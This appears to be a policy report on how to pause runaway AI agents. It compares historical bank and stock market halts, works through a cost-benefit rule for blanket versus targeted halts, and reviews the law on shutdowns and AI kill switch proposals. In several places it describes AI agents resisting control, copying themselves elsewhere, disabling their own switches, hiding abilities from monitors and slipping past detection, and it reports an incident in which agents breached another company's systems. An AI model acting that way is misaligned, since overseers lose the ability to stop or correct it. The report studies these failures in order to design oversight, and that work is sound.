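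These accounts show what kinds of trouble people had, but not how many families went without food or medicine. They also come from a country where most shopkeepers knew their customers and could decide whom to trust with credit.

### Why depositors brought the money back

Silber thinks sorting the banks can't explain the success, because anyone who understood banking knew that officials couldn't examine thousands of banks in a week. He credits a guarantee that the government never formally announced. Normally, the Federal Reserve needed gold worth 40% of the notes it issued. The new law let it print emergency notes backed by a bank's loans and other assets. If depositors ran on a reopened bank, the bank could hand over those assets and get enough cash to pay everyone.

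The regional Reserve Banks might still have refused risky assets, so on March 11 Roosevelt promised by telegram to ask Congress to cover their losses. Newspapers reported that bankers believed the government now backed all deposits in reopened banks. Most Americans didn't read those reports, but Silber argues that the guarantee won over bankers and the press, who could otherwise have contradicted the president. So much cash came back that banks needed few of the emergency notes.

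Dighe agrees that the review was rough but thinks it mattered because the public believed in it. The head of the Philadelphia Reserve Bank had 800 examination reports to read in a weekend. Instead, he and the president of a local bank listed the banks they thought were sound. His counterpart in San Francisco opposed reopening Bank of America, which had a million depositors. But he wouldn't take responsibility for keeping it closed, so the treasury secretary let it open.

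Depositors' behavior after the holiday gives Dighe some support. Roosevelt had told them that a bank opening later in the week was as sound as one opening on Monday. But Jaremski and colleagues found that banks that reopened quickly gained more deposits than comparable or stronger banks that reopened days or weeks later, and the difference lasted for a decade. If depositors had relied entirely on a guarantee covering every reopened bank, the date should have made little difference. However, some may simply have needed a bank that Monday and stayed with it.

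The shift in deposits had no measurable effect on how fast local economies recovered, but it hurt the banks that opened late. AI agents could be hurt in a similar way, though this is an inference. If a card network readmits agents in batches, customers may avoid those in the last batch, even if the network chose the order for convenience.

### New York in 1914 and Hong Kong in 1987

Less than 15 minutes before trading was due to start on July 31, 1914, as war broke out in Europe, the New York Stock Exchange decided to close. Treasury Secretary William McAdoo wanted to keep Europeans from selling their American shares and taking the proceeds home in gold. The exchange set no end date. The banks stayed open, and the Treasury supplied them with about $386 million in emergency currency. The new Federal Reserve Banks opened on November 16. The exchange reopened for bonds on November 28, according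 to The Saturday Evening Post's *Why Wall Street Closed Its Doors for Four Months* (2023), and for shares in mid-December.

Shares continued to trade in New Street, behind the exchange. In the earlier paper *What Happened to Liquidity When World War I Shut the NYSE?*, Silber (2003) used price quotes from that market to see how well it worked. On average, 8,000 to 12,000 shares traded there each day in the fall, compared with about 250,000 a day in the same stocks before the closure. The gap between the buying and selling price averaged 2.47%, up from 1.34%. Someone who bought $10,000 of shares and immediately sold them would have lost about $247 instead of $134.

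The exchange tried to limit the New Street market. It persuaded leading newspapers not to print New Street prices and let its own members trade through its clearinghouse, but only at July 30 prices or higher. When shares were worth less than that, sellers found no buyers at the clearinghouse but could always sell on New Street at some price. New Street prices in Silber's sample, which ends in late October, averaged no more than about 9% below those of July 30. Silber thinks this outlet reduced the pressure to reopen the exchange. Critics of Iran's Internet Pro made much the same argument about exemptions. When the exchange did reopen, the feared flood of selling didn't come, and the street market disappeared.

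Hong Kong's closure was much shorter but went worse. On October 19, 1987, its stock market fell about 11%, and New York's then fell 22.6%. The next morning, the Hong Kong exchange suspended trading for four days. Its committee feared panic selling and bank runs, and brokers had a backlog of more than 250,000 trades to settle, according to the Securities and Futures Commission's *The Closure of the Stock Exchange of Hong Kong* (1988), which reproduces an official inquiry.

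The closure quickly affected people outside the exchange. All but two of the companies running unit trusts, funds that pool small investors' money, stopped letting customers cash out. The futures exchange, where people bet on the level of the stock market, also closed. Many of its customers had abandoned losing bets, and the company that guaranteed the bets had only HK$22.5 million. Over the weekend the government and a group of banks and brokers put together a HK$2 billion loan to rescue the guarantee company.

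Both exchanges reopened on Monday, October 26, and the stock market fell 33% in a day. That night the authorities arranged another HK$2 billion, which nobody had to use. Part of the fall would have happened anyway, because other markets had been falling while Hong Kong's was shut. The pause gave officials time to save the futures market, which used HK$1.795 billion of the first loan. But no other major financial center had closed, and brokers said foreign investors were leaving in disgust, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Brokers decry markets as a `bad joke'*.

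### Cyprus in 2013 and Greece in 2015

More recent bank holidays left part of the payment system running, because cash machines and cards can work while branches are shut. Cyprus closed its banks while it negotiated a rescue from other European countries and the International Monetary Fund. Greece closed its banks when talks with its creditors broke down and the European Central Bank stopped increasing emergency lending to Greek banks.

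| | Cyprus, 2013 | Greece, 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 12 days in March | Three weeks, from June 29 |
| What still worked | Cash machines, with limits | Cash machines, up to €60 a day; cards and transfers within Greece |
| What the authorities did meanwhile | Dropped a tax on all deposits; agreed to close one big bank and impose losses on large deposits | Held a referendum, then agreed to a new rescue program |
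| Limits at reopening | €300 a day in cash; restrictions on transfers | €420 a week in cash; restrictions on transfers abroad |
| End of the last restrictions | 2015 | 2019 |

Neither reopening set off a new run, but limits on withdrawals would have prevented one in any case. The Greek stock exchange, which had closed at the same time, stayed shut for two more weeks, and share prices then fell about 16% in a day. In both countries, the restrictions lasted longer than the closure, so a firm could still have few ways to pay a foreign supplier long after its bank had reopened.

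### Six months without the main banks in Ireland

In 1970, a dispute with staff closed Ireland's main banks from the start of May until mid-November. Nobody ordered the closure as an emergency measure, so it shows how people manage without banks when no panic has come first. People went on writing checks, although no bank would pay them until the dispute ended. Shops and pubs accepted the checks, exchanged some for cash from their tills and used others to pay suppliers.

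The economist Antoin Murphy later attributed people's willingness to keep accepting checks to local knowledge. A pub owner who had served someone for years had a fair idea whether that person's check was good. Cash was still in circulation, and some smaller banks stayed open. People also expected the main banks to return and honor the checks. The arrangement worked less well for large loans, foreign payments and dealings between strangers. The banks needed months to clear the backlog.

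The café owner could probably get a water filter on credit from a shop down the road. An agent that picks the cheapest of 500 suppliers may never have dealt with that supplier before, so the supplier would have little reason to accept the agent's promise to pay later. This is an inference, but it suggests that businesses should keep a few suppliers who would give them credit during a halt on payments.

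### When people see the pause coming

People who expect to be unable to withdraw or sell tomorrow have a reason to do it today. Michigan closed its banks on February 14, 1933, to keep one Detroit bank from failing, and Silber thinks this set off the national panic it was meant to prevent. Almost all the rise in the public's cash holdings came after that date. The governors of Ohio and Indiana publicly ruled out closing their states' banks. The historian Robert Fuller, whose work the Cato Institute summarizes, also found that depositors panicked only after states began closing banks or limiting withdrawals. The failure of a big Detroit bank might have frightened depositors too, so the closure may not have caused all of the panic.

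During the panic of 1907, J.P. Morgan refused to let the New York exchange close early because he feared that closing might alarm investors further, according to *Stocks Gold and War* (2009), by a different Silber.

Automatic rules can make the problem worse, because everyone can see how close the market is to a halt. China introduced a circuit breaker in January 2016. If an index of 300 large companies fell 5%, all share trading stopped for 15 minutes, and if it fell 7%, the market closed for the day. On January 4, the first trading day under the rule, the market hit both limits. On January 7 it fell 5% within 15 minutes of opening, then reached 7% within a minute or two of trading resuming. The regulator suspended the rule that evening. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* concludes that the halts failed to stabilize the market and delayed price adjustments.

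*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) explains how a circuit breaker can make a halt more likely, which economists call the magnet effect. The paper compares a mathematical model of a stock market with and without a circuit breaker, as MIT Sloan describes. Suppose an investor has bought $100 of shares with $60 of borrowed money. While the market is open, the investor can sell a few shares at a time as the price falls. The investor can't sell during a halt, and if the shares are worth 40% less when trading resumes, all the investor's own money is gone. It is therefore safer to sell before the halt. Those sales make prices swing more sharply, so the market is more likely to hit the limit that triggers the halt.

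Chen and colleagues report that evidence from real trading supports these predictions. But the model doesn't show that China's rule caused the whole fall. Investors had other reasons to sell that week, including a weakening currency. The model also doesn't show that every circuit breaker is harmful, since a halt can leave investors better or worse off overall, depending on why they trade. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, another theoretical study, finds that the magnet effect is weaker if the trigger is the size of price swings instead of a particular price.

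The circuit breakers that Tomašev and colleagues propose for an agent economy could have the same weakness. A card network might, for example, announce that it will halt all agent payments if they reach 10,000 a minute. If agents were making 8,000 a minute and their owners had told them to avoid late payments, they might start paying early as the limit got closer. Just 2,000 early payments in one minute, or one in every 240 of the next hour's payments, would trigger the halt. The network could keep the limit secret, but then a hospital or a payroll firm couldn't plan for it. Slowing payments gradually as they approach the limit might be better, because agents would have less to gain by paying early.

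### Three conditions, each with an awkward case

The closures suggest three things that might make a pause work: a stated end, useful work during the pause, and a credible guarantee at reopening. These are reasonable guesses, not established rules, because the cases are few and differ in many ways.

Announcing an end date does little by itself to stop a rush to sell or withdraw money. Hong Kong's exchange reopened after four days as planned, and the market still fell 33%. Roosevelt missed his first deadline for reopening the banks, and New York's exchange set none in 1914, yet both reopenings went well. An end date is more useful for limiting collateral damage, because it helps a shop decide how much credit to give and a hospital decide how much medicine to order. If the authority halting AI agents can't promise a date for restarting them, it could at least promise a date for its next decision.

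People have to use the pause to deal with whatever caused the rush. China's 15-minute break was too short to fix anything. Hong Kong officials did a great deal in a few days, and their loan dealt with unpaid bets on the futures exchange, but investors still didn't think shares were worth the previous week's prices. With runaway agents, engineers would have to find and correct the fault before the pause ends. If they can't, a fixed-term pause will only postpone the harm, unless the authority can keep the dangerous agents stopped when it lets the others restart.

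According to Silber, a guarantee was central to the American success. Cyprus avoided a run when it reopened its banks, although it had no convincing guarantee and its government had just proposed taking money even from small, insured deposits. It instead limited withdrawals and transfers, and took two years to remove those limits. Limits can therefore replace a guarantee, but they restrict depositors' access to their money after the pause has officially ended. In a halt to AI agents, a card network might guarantee that it will honor every payment it accepted beforehand. Sellers could then ship those orders without waiting, and buyers would have less reason to pay twice.

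### How agents differ from depositors

A bank becomes safer when its depositors believe it is safe, because they stop withdrawing money. This is why a hurried and partly arbitrary review of banks could work in 1933. But public confidence does not repair a faulty AI agent. If a model provider wrongly declared its agents sound after a weekend's review, they would resume doing damage once restarted.

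In a bank run, almost everyone in line adds to the danger, so a bank holiday mostly stops people who are contributing to the problem. Runaway agents, by contrast, may be a tiny minority. In the earlier example, only 500 of a million agents were harmful, so a blanket pause would mostly stop harmless ones.

Agents can also react much faster. The rush that followed Michigan's closure took almost three weeks to shut banks across the country, which gave officials time to meet and draft an order for a national bank holiday. Agents that monitor news or payment limits could respond to a rumor of a halt within seconds, and many agents running on the same model might respond the same way. Whoever plans a halt may therefore have to prepare it without announcing it and have exemptions for hospitals and other essential users ready beforehand.

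Most agents, though, act for a person or firm that can be frightened or reassured much as a depositor can. A business that expects a halt may tell its agent to pay every invoice today, but may leave the agent alone if it trusts the reopening date. A talk like Roosevelt's radio address might therefore reassure the owners, even though it would have no effect on the agents themselves.

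## Choosing between a targeted and a blanket halt

A blanket halt that stops mostly harmless agents may still be worth ordering if it would take too long to find the harmful ones. The choice depends on how quickly each kind of halt works, how much harm it fails to stop and how much damage it does to everyone else.

### A decision rule

Suppose an alarm suggests that AI agents are making fraudulent payments through a card network. The network can find the accounts responsible and block them, or it can refuse every agent's payments at once. The blanket halt is the better choice when

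p × [h × (Tt − Tb) + R] > Cb − Ct

| Term | Meaning | Made-up value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that the alarm is real | 0.5 |
| h | Harm the runaway agents do per hour | $20 million |
| Tt | Hours before a targeted halt takes effect | 6 |
| Tb | Hours before a blanket halt takes effect | 0.5 |
| R | Extra harm that a targeted halt leaves running, such as fraud from accounts it misses | $30 million |
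| Cb | Collateral damage from the blanket halt | $15 million for each hour it lasts |
| Ct | Collateral damage from the targeted halt | $5 million |

The left side is the extra harm the blanket halt prevents on average. If the alarm is real, the blanket halt prevents $110 million in harm by taking effect 5.5 hours sooner, plus the $30 million that the targeted halt would miss, for a total of $140 million. The alarm has a one in two chance of being real, so the left side is $70 million.

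The right side is the extra collateral damage. It isn't multiplied by p because a halt hurts bystanders even if the alarm is false. An eight-hour blanket halt does $120 million in damage, $115 million more than the targeted halt does, so the network should block individual accounts instead. A four-hour blanket halt does only $55 million more damage than the targeted one, so it is the better choice. The two options are equally good at five hours.

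An official needs only a rough estimate of the chance that the alarm is real. With these figures, the eight-hour halt is worth ordering only if that chance is above 82%, and the four-hour halt only if it is above 39%.

### Where the rule can mislead

The four-hour halt passes the test only if the harm doesn't start again when the halt ends. If engineers still need six hours to find the accounts, the agents could resume after 4.5 hours. The halt would then have prevented four hours of harm, worth $40 million on average, at a cost of $60 million. A halt that only delays the agents saves $10 million an hour and costs $15 million an hour, so no such halt is worthwhile at these prices. Gruetzemacher (2026) similarly warns in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* that if the authorities lift a halt before they have removed the threat, they are back roughly where they started.

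Irreversible harm, such as a death, is harder to fit into the formula than a fraudulent payment, which a bank can refund. Suppose there is also a 1% chance of a $10 billion disaster that only the blanket halt would prevent. That adds $100 million to the left side, enough to justify the eight-hour halt. A 0.1% chance adds only $10 million, which isn't enough. Nobody has the data to tell 1% from 0.1% for a disaster that has never happened.

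A blanket halt can kill people, for example by keeping a hospital from ordering medicine, so not every chance of catastrophe justifies stopping everything. The formula should include unlikely disasters that a halt could cause as well as those it could prevent.

The other figures can be just as uncertain. Two calculators gave estimates about a hundredfold apart for a day of network shutdown in Bangladesh, and an error that large in Cb would outweigh everything else in the rule. Detectors also raise many false alarms when harmful agents are rare, so p may be much lower than a detector's accuracy suggests. The rule is most useful for finding which estimate would change the decision, so that staff with limited time can check that one.

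### Acting before anyone knows the source

Sometimes people have to act before they know whom to target. In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe an exercise about this that they ran four times at RAND, a US research organization. Across the four runs, 50 participants, 17 of them current or former government officials, played the president's senior national security advisers. In the scenario, a cyberattack hits vehicles, drones, and water and power systems across the United States, and 26 people die in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the game, the advisers learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and have spread around the world.

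Before they knew who was behind the attack, participants considered incompatible responses. If it was China, they thought the United States should mobilize quickly to head off Chinese action around Taiwan. If it was AI agents, they thought the United States would need China's help to lock down networks. Participants therefore looked for steps that made sense in either case, such as strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure and isolating data centers that the attacker might have compromised. They were also more willing to accept disruptive measures because they didn't know whether more attacks would follow.

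But the participants also wanted narrower options than they had. They didn't know which systems were most at risk, and they doubted that the government could carry out a wide shutdown. They asked what secondary damage their emergency measures would do to society. The exercise therefore gives some support for acting before anyone has identified the attacker, but not for stopping everything. It can't show whether any of the measures would work, because RAND wrote the scenario and no real system was involved.

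Hugging Face acted without knowing the source in July 2026, when it stopped an intrusion four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. During those four days, an official who wanted to halt the agents at their source wouldn't have known which model provider to call. If a targeted halt takes 96 hours instead of six, the left side of the formula rises from $70 million to $970 million, and even the eight-hour blanket halt easily passes the test.

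However, nobody had to shut down every model provider, because Hugging Face's own defenses were enough. Defenders can limit a halt to the systems under attack without knowing where the attack came from. The incident is therefore better evidence for strong defenses at likely victims than for blanket halts. But Hugging Face is a technology company with its own security staff, and a pharmacy attacked in the same way might have had to wait for someone else to act.

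### How harmful AI systems have been stopped

Perez found that nothing stopped the AI system in about 80% of 1,213 incidents, but the reasons he gives for the missing stops suggest a remedy other than broader shutdown mechanisms.

| Why nothing stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Someone could have stopped it but didn't | 340 |
| The technical means existed, but nobody had clear authority to use them | 506 |
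| The technical means didn't exist | 126 |

A more powerful switch would have helped most directly in the 126 cases where the technical means were lacking. The figure of 506 depends partly on Perez's rule for classifying incidents. He counted deepfakes and similar content as a legal problem, although he notes that nobody can reliably screen out such content in advance.

The pattern is different for systems that act with little supervision. In 35 incidents with such systems, a stop was possible in principle but missing, and 30 of these lacked the technical means to stop the system. Of those 30, 23 involved vehicles or robots. Only six involved software agents, which is too few to support a general conclusion about agents that buy things or write code.

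Companies' own decisions accounted for 76 of the 241 stops that did happen, more than any other cause. In 2016, for example, Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline within a day after it began producing racist and antisemitic posts. Everyone who used Tay lost it, but Microsoft didn't have to stop anything else. Perez's categories cover who or what stopped a system but not how many harmless users lost service, so they can't show whether broad or narrow halts work better.

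He also describes one blanket response and one targeted one. In 2019, regulators around the world grounded every Boeing 737 MAX after two crashes, before investigators had established the cause. In 2023, the US car safety regulator recalled about two million Teslas over a steering feature, and Tesla added alerts and restrictions through a software update. The decision rule helps explain the difference. Nobody could say which 737 MAX might crash next, and a crash is irreversible, whereas Tesla could change one feature in every car while the cars stayed on the road.

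### The risks of a very broad halt

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers shutting down the entire internet to stop an AI that has spread around the world and threatens imminent catastrophe. It also considers a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, which would damage electronics over a wide area, and specialized AI tools for fighting the rogue one. Vermeer told Vox that people "throw out these wild options" as though they were viable (*How to kill a rogue AI*).

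According to Gruetzemacher, Vermeer considers a complete global shutdown particularly difficult. Gruetzemacher thinks a partial shutdown could still disrupt a rogue AI but would probably not stop it from spreading. A partial shutdown might therefore do enormous collateral damage and fail to prevent much of the harm. The decision rule can account for this because R can be negative. Suppose the blanket halt in the card network example failed to prevent $50 million of harm because agents switched to bank transfers, while the targeted halt failed to prevent $30 million. R would then be −$20 million and the left side $45 million, so even the four-hour halt would fail the test.

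A broad halt can also keep causing damage after it ends. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US government banned deepwater drilling for six months. A federal court faulted the government for assuming that every deepwater rig was as dangerous as the one that had failed, but officials soon issued a second ban to the same effect. Perez recounts that rigs left the Gulf of Mexico and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. He also cites an estimate that the Gulf Coast lost about 60,000 jobs, though the spill itself may have caused some of those losses. An estimate of Cb that counts only the hours of the halt would miss this kind of damage.

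A switch that can stop everything is also an attractive target for attackers. Participants in two of the RAND exercises worried that putting shutdown switches in many connected products could threaten security and civil rights. Some thought the switches would have to be hardware, since an attacker who controlled the software might disable a software switch. The Washington Examiner opinion article *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) dismisses mandatory switches as bad policy inspired by science fiction.

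People have already interfered with emergency stops. Perez describes a 2017 attack on an industrial plant's safety controllers, which responded by shutting the plant down. The British train operator Greater Anglia recorded 219 malicious uses of its emergency alarms in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delays.

Gruetzemacher wants automatic stops to disconnect the AI if anyone tampers with them, so that an agent can't stay running by disabling its own switch. But an attacker could then cause a blanket halt by damaging the switch. If there were a 2% chance each year that someone wrongly triggered a day-long halt costing $15 million an hour, the average cost would be $7.2 million a year. The decision rule applies only after an alarm, so it leaves this cost out, and whoever decides whether to build the switch needs to count it separately.

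### Schemes that start small

A graduated scheme starts with a narrow halt and widens it if necessary, like the circuit breakers proposed for an agent economy. Companies have already built such schemes. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, OpenAI changed its emergency procedures after the Hugging Face incident. An AI monitor now reads agents' written reasoning and alerts staff to apparent danger, and they must pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI says this monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. MuleSoft, a software company owned by Salesforce, sells a product that can block a single request or, in an emergency, a customer's whole account.

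The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before Congress, would let the government order a slowdown instead of a shutdown, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026). Gruetzemacher's proposal includes the widest range of measures, from isolating a single system to cutting off electricity.

| Scheme | Narrowest halt | Broadest halt | What starts it |
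|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's procedure | The activity that set off the alert | The same activity, though OpenAI wants fully automatic shutdowns for severe cases | An AI monitor's alert |
| MuleSoft's product | One request | A company's whole account | An operator's decision |
| AI Kill Switch Act | One pattern of use | The whole AI system | A government order |
| Gruetzemacher's proposal | One system | Power and industrial production | An automatic trigger for accidents, or an official's decision if an AI is resisting control |

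The bill's sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, but it might not have covered that incident. It applies to systems that a company offers to others and to incidents outside structured testing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026). The breach began in a test of a model OpenAI had not released. The bill would also give companies up to 15 days to report an incident, and a fast-moving agent could finish its work before then.

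OpenAI's half-hour check is a sensible idea. The next table applies a similar check to the card network example. The figures are averages in millions of dollars, assuming that the check is always right and that there is a 50% chance the alarm is real.

| Plan | Collateral damage | Harm from the agents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted halt now | 5 | 75 | 80 |
| Four-hour blanket halt now | 60 | 5 | 65 |
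| Eight-hour blanket halt now | 120 | 5 | 125 |
| Check, then a four-hour blanket halt if the alarm is real | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Check, then an eight-hour blanket halt if the alarm is real | 60 | 10 | 70 |

The check lets the agents run for another half hour, which adds $5 million in harm on average. But it avoids half of the blanket halts, so even the eight-hour halt becomes cheaper than blocking accounts immediately. The check would be less useful if the agents could do something irreversible within that half hour, or if staff often got the answer wrong.

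No scheme can respond to an attack that its monitor misses, so a narrow first step may never begin. Axios reports that Anthropic's monitoring, tested ten times against each of 40 simulated attacks, missed 20 of them every time and caught only eight every time. These results don't give a detection rate for today's agents, because Anthropic designed the attacks specially and the report covers an older model, Claude Opus 4.6.

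Escalating in steps has its own problems. Gruetzemacher separates accidents, such as agents reacting to each other too fast for people to intervene, from an AI that actively resists control. An automatic stop with a quick reset suits an accident, but if an AI is resisting, officials should keep each measure in place until they have verified that the threat is gone. Responders may not know at the start which they are facing, much as the RAND participants didn't know who had attacked. A mild first step might also warn a resisting AI and give it time to copy itself elsewhere.

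The jump from one step to the next may also be large. Gruetzemacher expects that an incident too big to stop at one data center would rarely involve only two or three, so the next step could be shutting down whole cloud regions or parts of the internet. The most extreme step, cutting off power, would probably disrupt medical care, food and water for billions of people. Gruetzemacher would reserve it for an imminent loss of human control and generally would not let an automatic system trigger it, because a false alarm would be so destructive.

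### Preparing for either choice

Preparation can change which halt is better. If agents had reliable identifiers and the card network could find the harmful accounts in two hours instead of six, the left side of the formula would fall from $70 million to $30 million. Even the four-hour blanket halt would then do more harm than good.

Backups make a blanket halt easier to justify. If shops and hospitals had other ways to pay, and the collateral damage fell from $15 million to $8 million an hour, the eight-hour halt would do only $59 million more damage than the targeted one and would pass the test. Gruetzemacher favors such preparation partly because officials will be more willing to order a necessary shutdown if they expect the damage to be manageable. Jackson (2026) makes a broader case for preparation in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*. He expects damaging AI accidents to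 become normal because agents act fast inside complex systems, leaving people little time to respond.

If shops and hospitals have backups, officials may expect little damage from a halt and order unnecessary ones more readily. Identifying the faulty agents faster doesn't have this drawback, since it limits both the harm from the agents and the harm to bystanders. But it doesn't help when every agent shares the faulty model, or when a payment network fails by accident. Shops and hospitals would still need their backups in those cases.

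## Who may order a halt, and the legal tests it must pass

Whoever orders a blanket halt needs the legal power to do so, even when the halt would prevent more harm than it causes. A court may later ask why a narrower order wouldn't have worked. Judges have learned how to answer that question mainly from cases about network shutdowns and blocked websites.

### Seven questions about a shutdown

Most countries have joined the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that protects freedom of expression. OHCHR, the UN's human rights office, explained what the treaty requires of governments that cut off communications in *Internet shutdowns* (2022). Together with the Indian case described below, its account gives seven questions:

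1. Does a published law allow this kind of shutdown? The law has to be precise, and one that mentions only "public order" or "national security" probably isn't.
2. Does the shutdown have a legitimate aim, such as public safety?
3. Is a restriction necessary, and would this one help achieve the aim?
4. Is it the least restrictive measure that would work?
5. Is it proportionate, or does it do more harm than the aim justifies?
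6. Does it have a time limit?
7. Can an independent body review it, and can the people it affects challenge it, even after it ends?

The government must prove it meets these conditions. OHCHR also wants a court or another independent body to approve a shutdown before it starts. It concludes that nothing can justify a blanket shutdown, and that a government may cut off a single service only as a last resort. These are recommendations, and some courts have required less.

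Courts disagree about the fourth question. In the earlier example, a detector stopped 475 of 500 harmful agents, while a blanket halt would have stopped them all. German courts reject a measure at this stage only if a milder one would work equally well. The detector is less effective, so the blanket halt would proceed to the fifth question. Canadian courts look for the least restrictive measure without insisting on equal effect, which favors the detector.

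India's Supreme Court combines the two approaches. It draws on the legal scholar David Bilchitz, who proposes that judges consider every feasible alternative that achieves the aim to a real and substantial degree, then compare them. Stopping 95% of 500 harmful agents would probably meet that standard, unless the remaining 25 could do enormous damage.

### India's ruling on Kashmir

Anuradha Bhasin, editor of the Kashmir Times, challenged the 2019 shutdown, which kept her from publishing the paper's Srinagar edition for two months. The Supreme Court of India ruled on her challenge in January 2020.

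Under Indian rules from 2017, the civil servant who heads the national home department or a state home department can suspend internet service. If that person can't be reached in time, another authorized senior official can issue the order, but it lapses unless the head of the department confirms it within 24 hours. A committee then reviews the order within five working days. The rules set no maximum length for a suspension.

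The judges ruled that the government may not suspend the internet indefinitely. They told the committee to review each suspension within seven working days of the previous review, and told the government to publish its orders so that people could challenge them. The government had argued that it lacked the technology to block only some services, but the judges rejected this because it would give the government a "free pass" to cut off the whole internet every time. Anthropic had a similar difficulty in June 2026, when it couldn't sort its users by nationality, though it was obeying an order rather than issuing one. By the Indian court's reasoning, a government should find out whether a company can carry out a narrow order before issuing it.

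The judgment did not end the shutdown. The judges had seen only eight of the government's orders and didn't know which were still in force, so they told officials to review every order and consider restoring essential services. Days later, people in some districts of the neighboring Jammu region could reach only essential sites on their phones, and people in Kashmir couldn't reach even those, CPJ (2020) reported. By May, petitioners were back before the Supreme Court of India, asking it to end the 2G speed limit. Fast mobile internet returned more than a year after the first ruling.

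Compliance has been weak in other ways too. The review committee consists entirely of senior officials, and two Indian digital rights groups told OHCHR that it isn't independent of the government. The law allows a suspension only for public safety or in a public emergency, which the judges had said must be serious. Yet in 2021, authorities in Rajasthan cut off the internet to stop cheating in an exam.

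### Rulings in West Africa and Europe

Togo shut down the internet during protests in September 2017 and was sued in the court of the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS), which hears human rights cases against member countries. In *Amnesty International Togo v. The Togolese Republic* (2020), the government argued that hate speech was spreading and that it feared a civil war. The judges held that freedom of expression depends so heavily on the internet that a government needs a law specifying when it may interfere with access. They awarded damages and ordered Togo to create a proper legal framework and not to repeat the shutdown, according to *Landmark Judgment* by Media Defence, a legal charity that represented the people who sued.

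When an IT consultant and a digital rights association sued Senegal over its shutdowns of June and July 2023, the government pointed to its communications law, but the judges found that this law did not clearly authorize a blanket suspension. According to Olatayo, in *A Review of L’Association des Utilisateurs des Technologies de l’Information*, the judges accepted that public order can be a legitimate aim but wanted concrete evidence of the "hateful and subversive messages" the government blamed. Senegal also hadn't shown that it considered milder measures, such as removing particular posts, suspending accounts or limiting the shutdown to areas with unrest.

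The ECOWAS Court (2025) also found that Senegal had violated the right to work. The consultant, Ndiaga Gueye, had lost jobs and missed deadlines because he couldn't get online. This part of the ruling may matter most for AI agents, because an agent has no rights of its own, and a café owner whose agent can't buy a water filter has lost a way of doing business more than a way of speaking. India's Supreme Court similarly held that the constitution protects trade over the internet. Applying either ruling to agents is an inference.

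None of this has reliably deterred governments. Guinea shut down the internet again in October 2020, four months after the Togo ruling, and the same court later condemned it (Media Defence, *ECOWAS Court condemns internet shutdown in Guinea*). Senegal suspended mobile internet again in February 2024, while it was still defending the earlier shutdowns in court, and justified the suspension in the same words (CPJ). It lost that case nearly two years after the earlier shutdowns.

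Courts can act while a shutdown is still under way, as Zimbabwe's High Court did in January 2019 when it ordered the government to restore the internet. But OHCHR found that delays are typical and that some cases last for years. Some judges may also drop a case once service returns, and many governments' broad discretion over national security can be another obstacle. Higher courts in Pakistan and Indonesia overturned rulings against shutdowns.

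The European Court of Human Rights has dealt more directly with collateral damage. In *Yıldırım v. Turkey* (2012), the authorities had blocked all of Google Sites, a service that hosts websites, in order to block one site, and a student lost access to his own academic site. In *Kharitonov v. Russia* (2020), a block on one site's address also blocked an unrelated site that carried news about publishing. The court ruled against both governments. In the Russian case, it held that a block must strictly target the illegal content and have "no arbitrary or excessive effects", whatever technical method the authorities use.

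A government can therefore violate the rights of bystanders even if its target is illegal. But less than nine months after the Russian ruling, Russia's attempt to slow Twitter also slowed Microsoft's and Reddit's websites. Spain must follow the same human rights convention, and blocks on football piracy there still affected hundreds of thousands of domain names in 2026.

### Existing powers over AI systems

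Perez surveyed forty AI laws, standards and company frameworks and found a binding requirement about stopping in only seven: the EU's AI Act, a California law on labeling AI content, two sets of Chinese rules, two Korean laws and a Vietnamese one. Only three of the seven provide a way to stop a system while it is running. One of the Korean laws lets the head of any central government agency demand an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. Vietnam lets its authorities require a temporary suspension after a serious incident.

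The survey leaves out laws not written for AI, so it understates what governments can do. The June 2026 directive, for instance, relied on export controls. European financial supervisors can also order a bank to stop using a designated technology supplier.

The EU's AI Act divides the power to stop a system among several people and bodies. Many of its rules apply to high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan.

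| Who | What they can or must do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| The person overseeing a high-risk system | Use the stop button, or something similar, that the provider must build in | No public authority can use it |
| The firm using the system | Suspend its own use if it has reason to suspect a risk | Other firms can carry on |
| National authority | Make the company correct, withdraw or recall the system | The company may get up to 15 working days |
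| European Commission | Make a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model | It has to act through the provider |

An agent that buys water filters probably wouldn't count as high-risk, so the Commission's power over the model would matter more. A provider that ignores the Commission faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act requires a high-risk system to be able to stop "in a safe state" but doesn't define that phrase.

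### What the AI Kill Switch Act would allow

The AI Kill Switch Act would create the first US power designed to stop a running AI system. Its sponsors introduced it on July 23, 2026, according to congressional records. The House sent it to a subcommittee on cybersecurity and infrastructure, and Perez found no further progress by early October.

The U.S. Congress's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require companies to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut a system down. At first, this would apply only to systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop and earned at least $500 million in the previous year. A card network or a cloud company that only rents out servers probably wouldn't be covered.

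The Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an order after any of four kinds of incident, if it happened outside structured testing:

- Someone or something interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage.
- The system hides an ability, intention or action from whatever monitors it or shuts it down.
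- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

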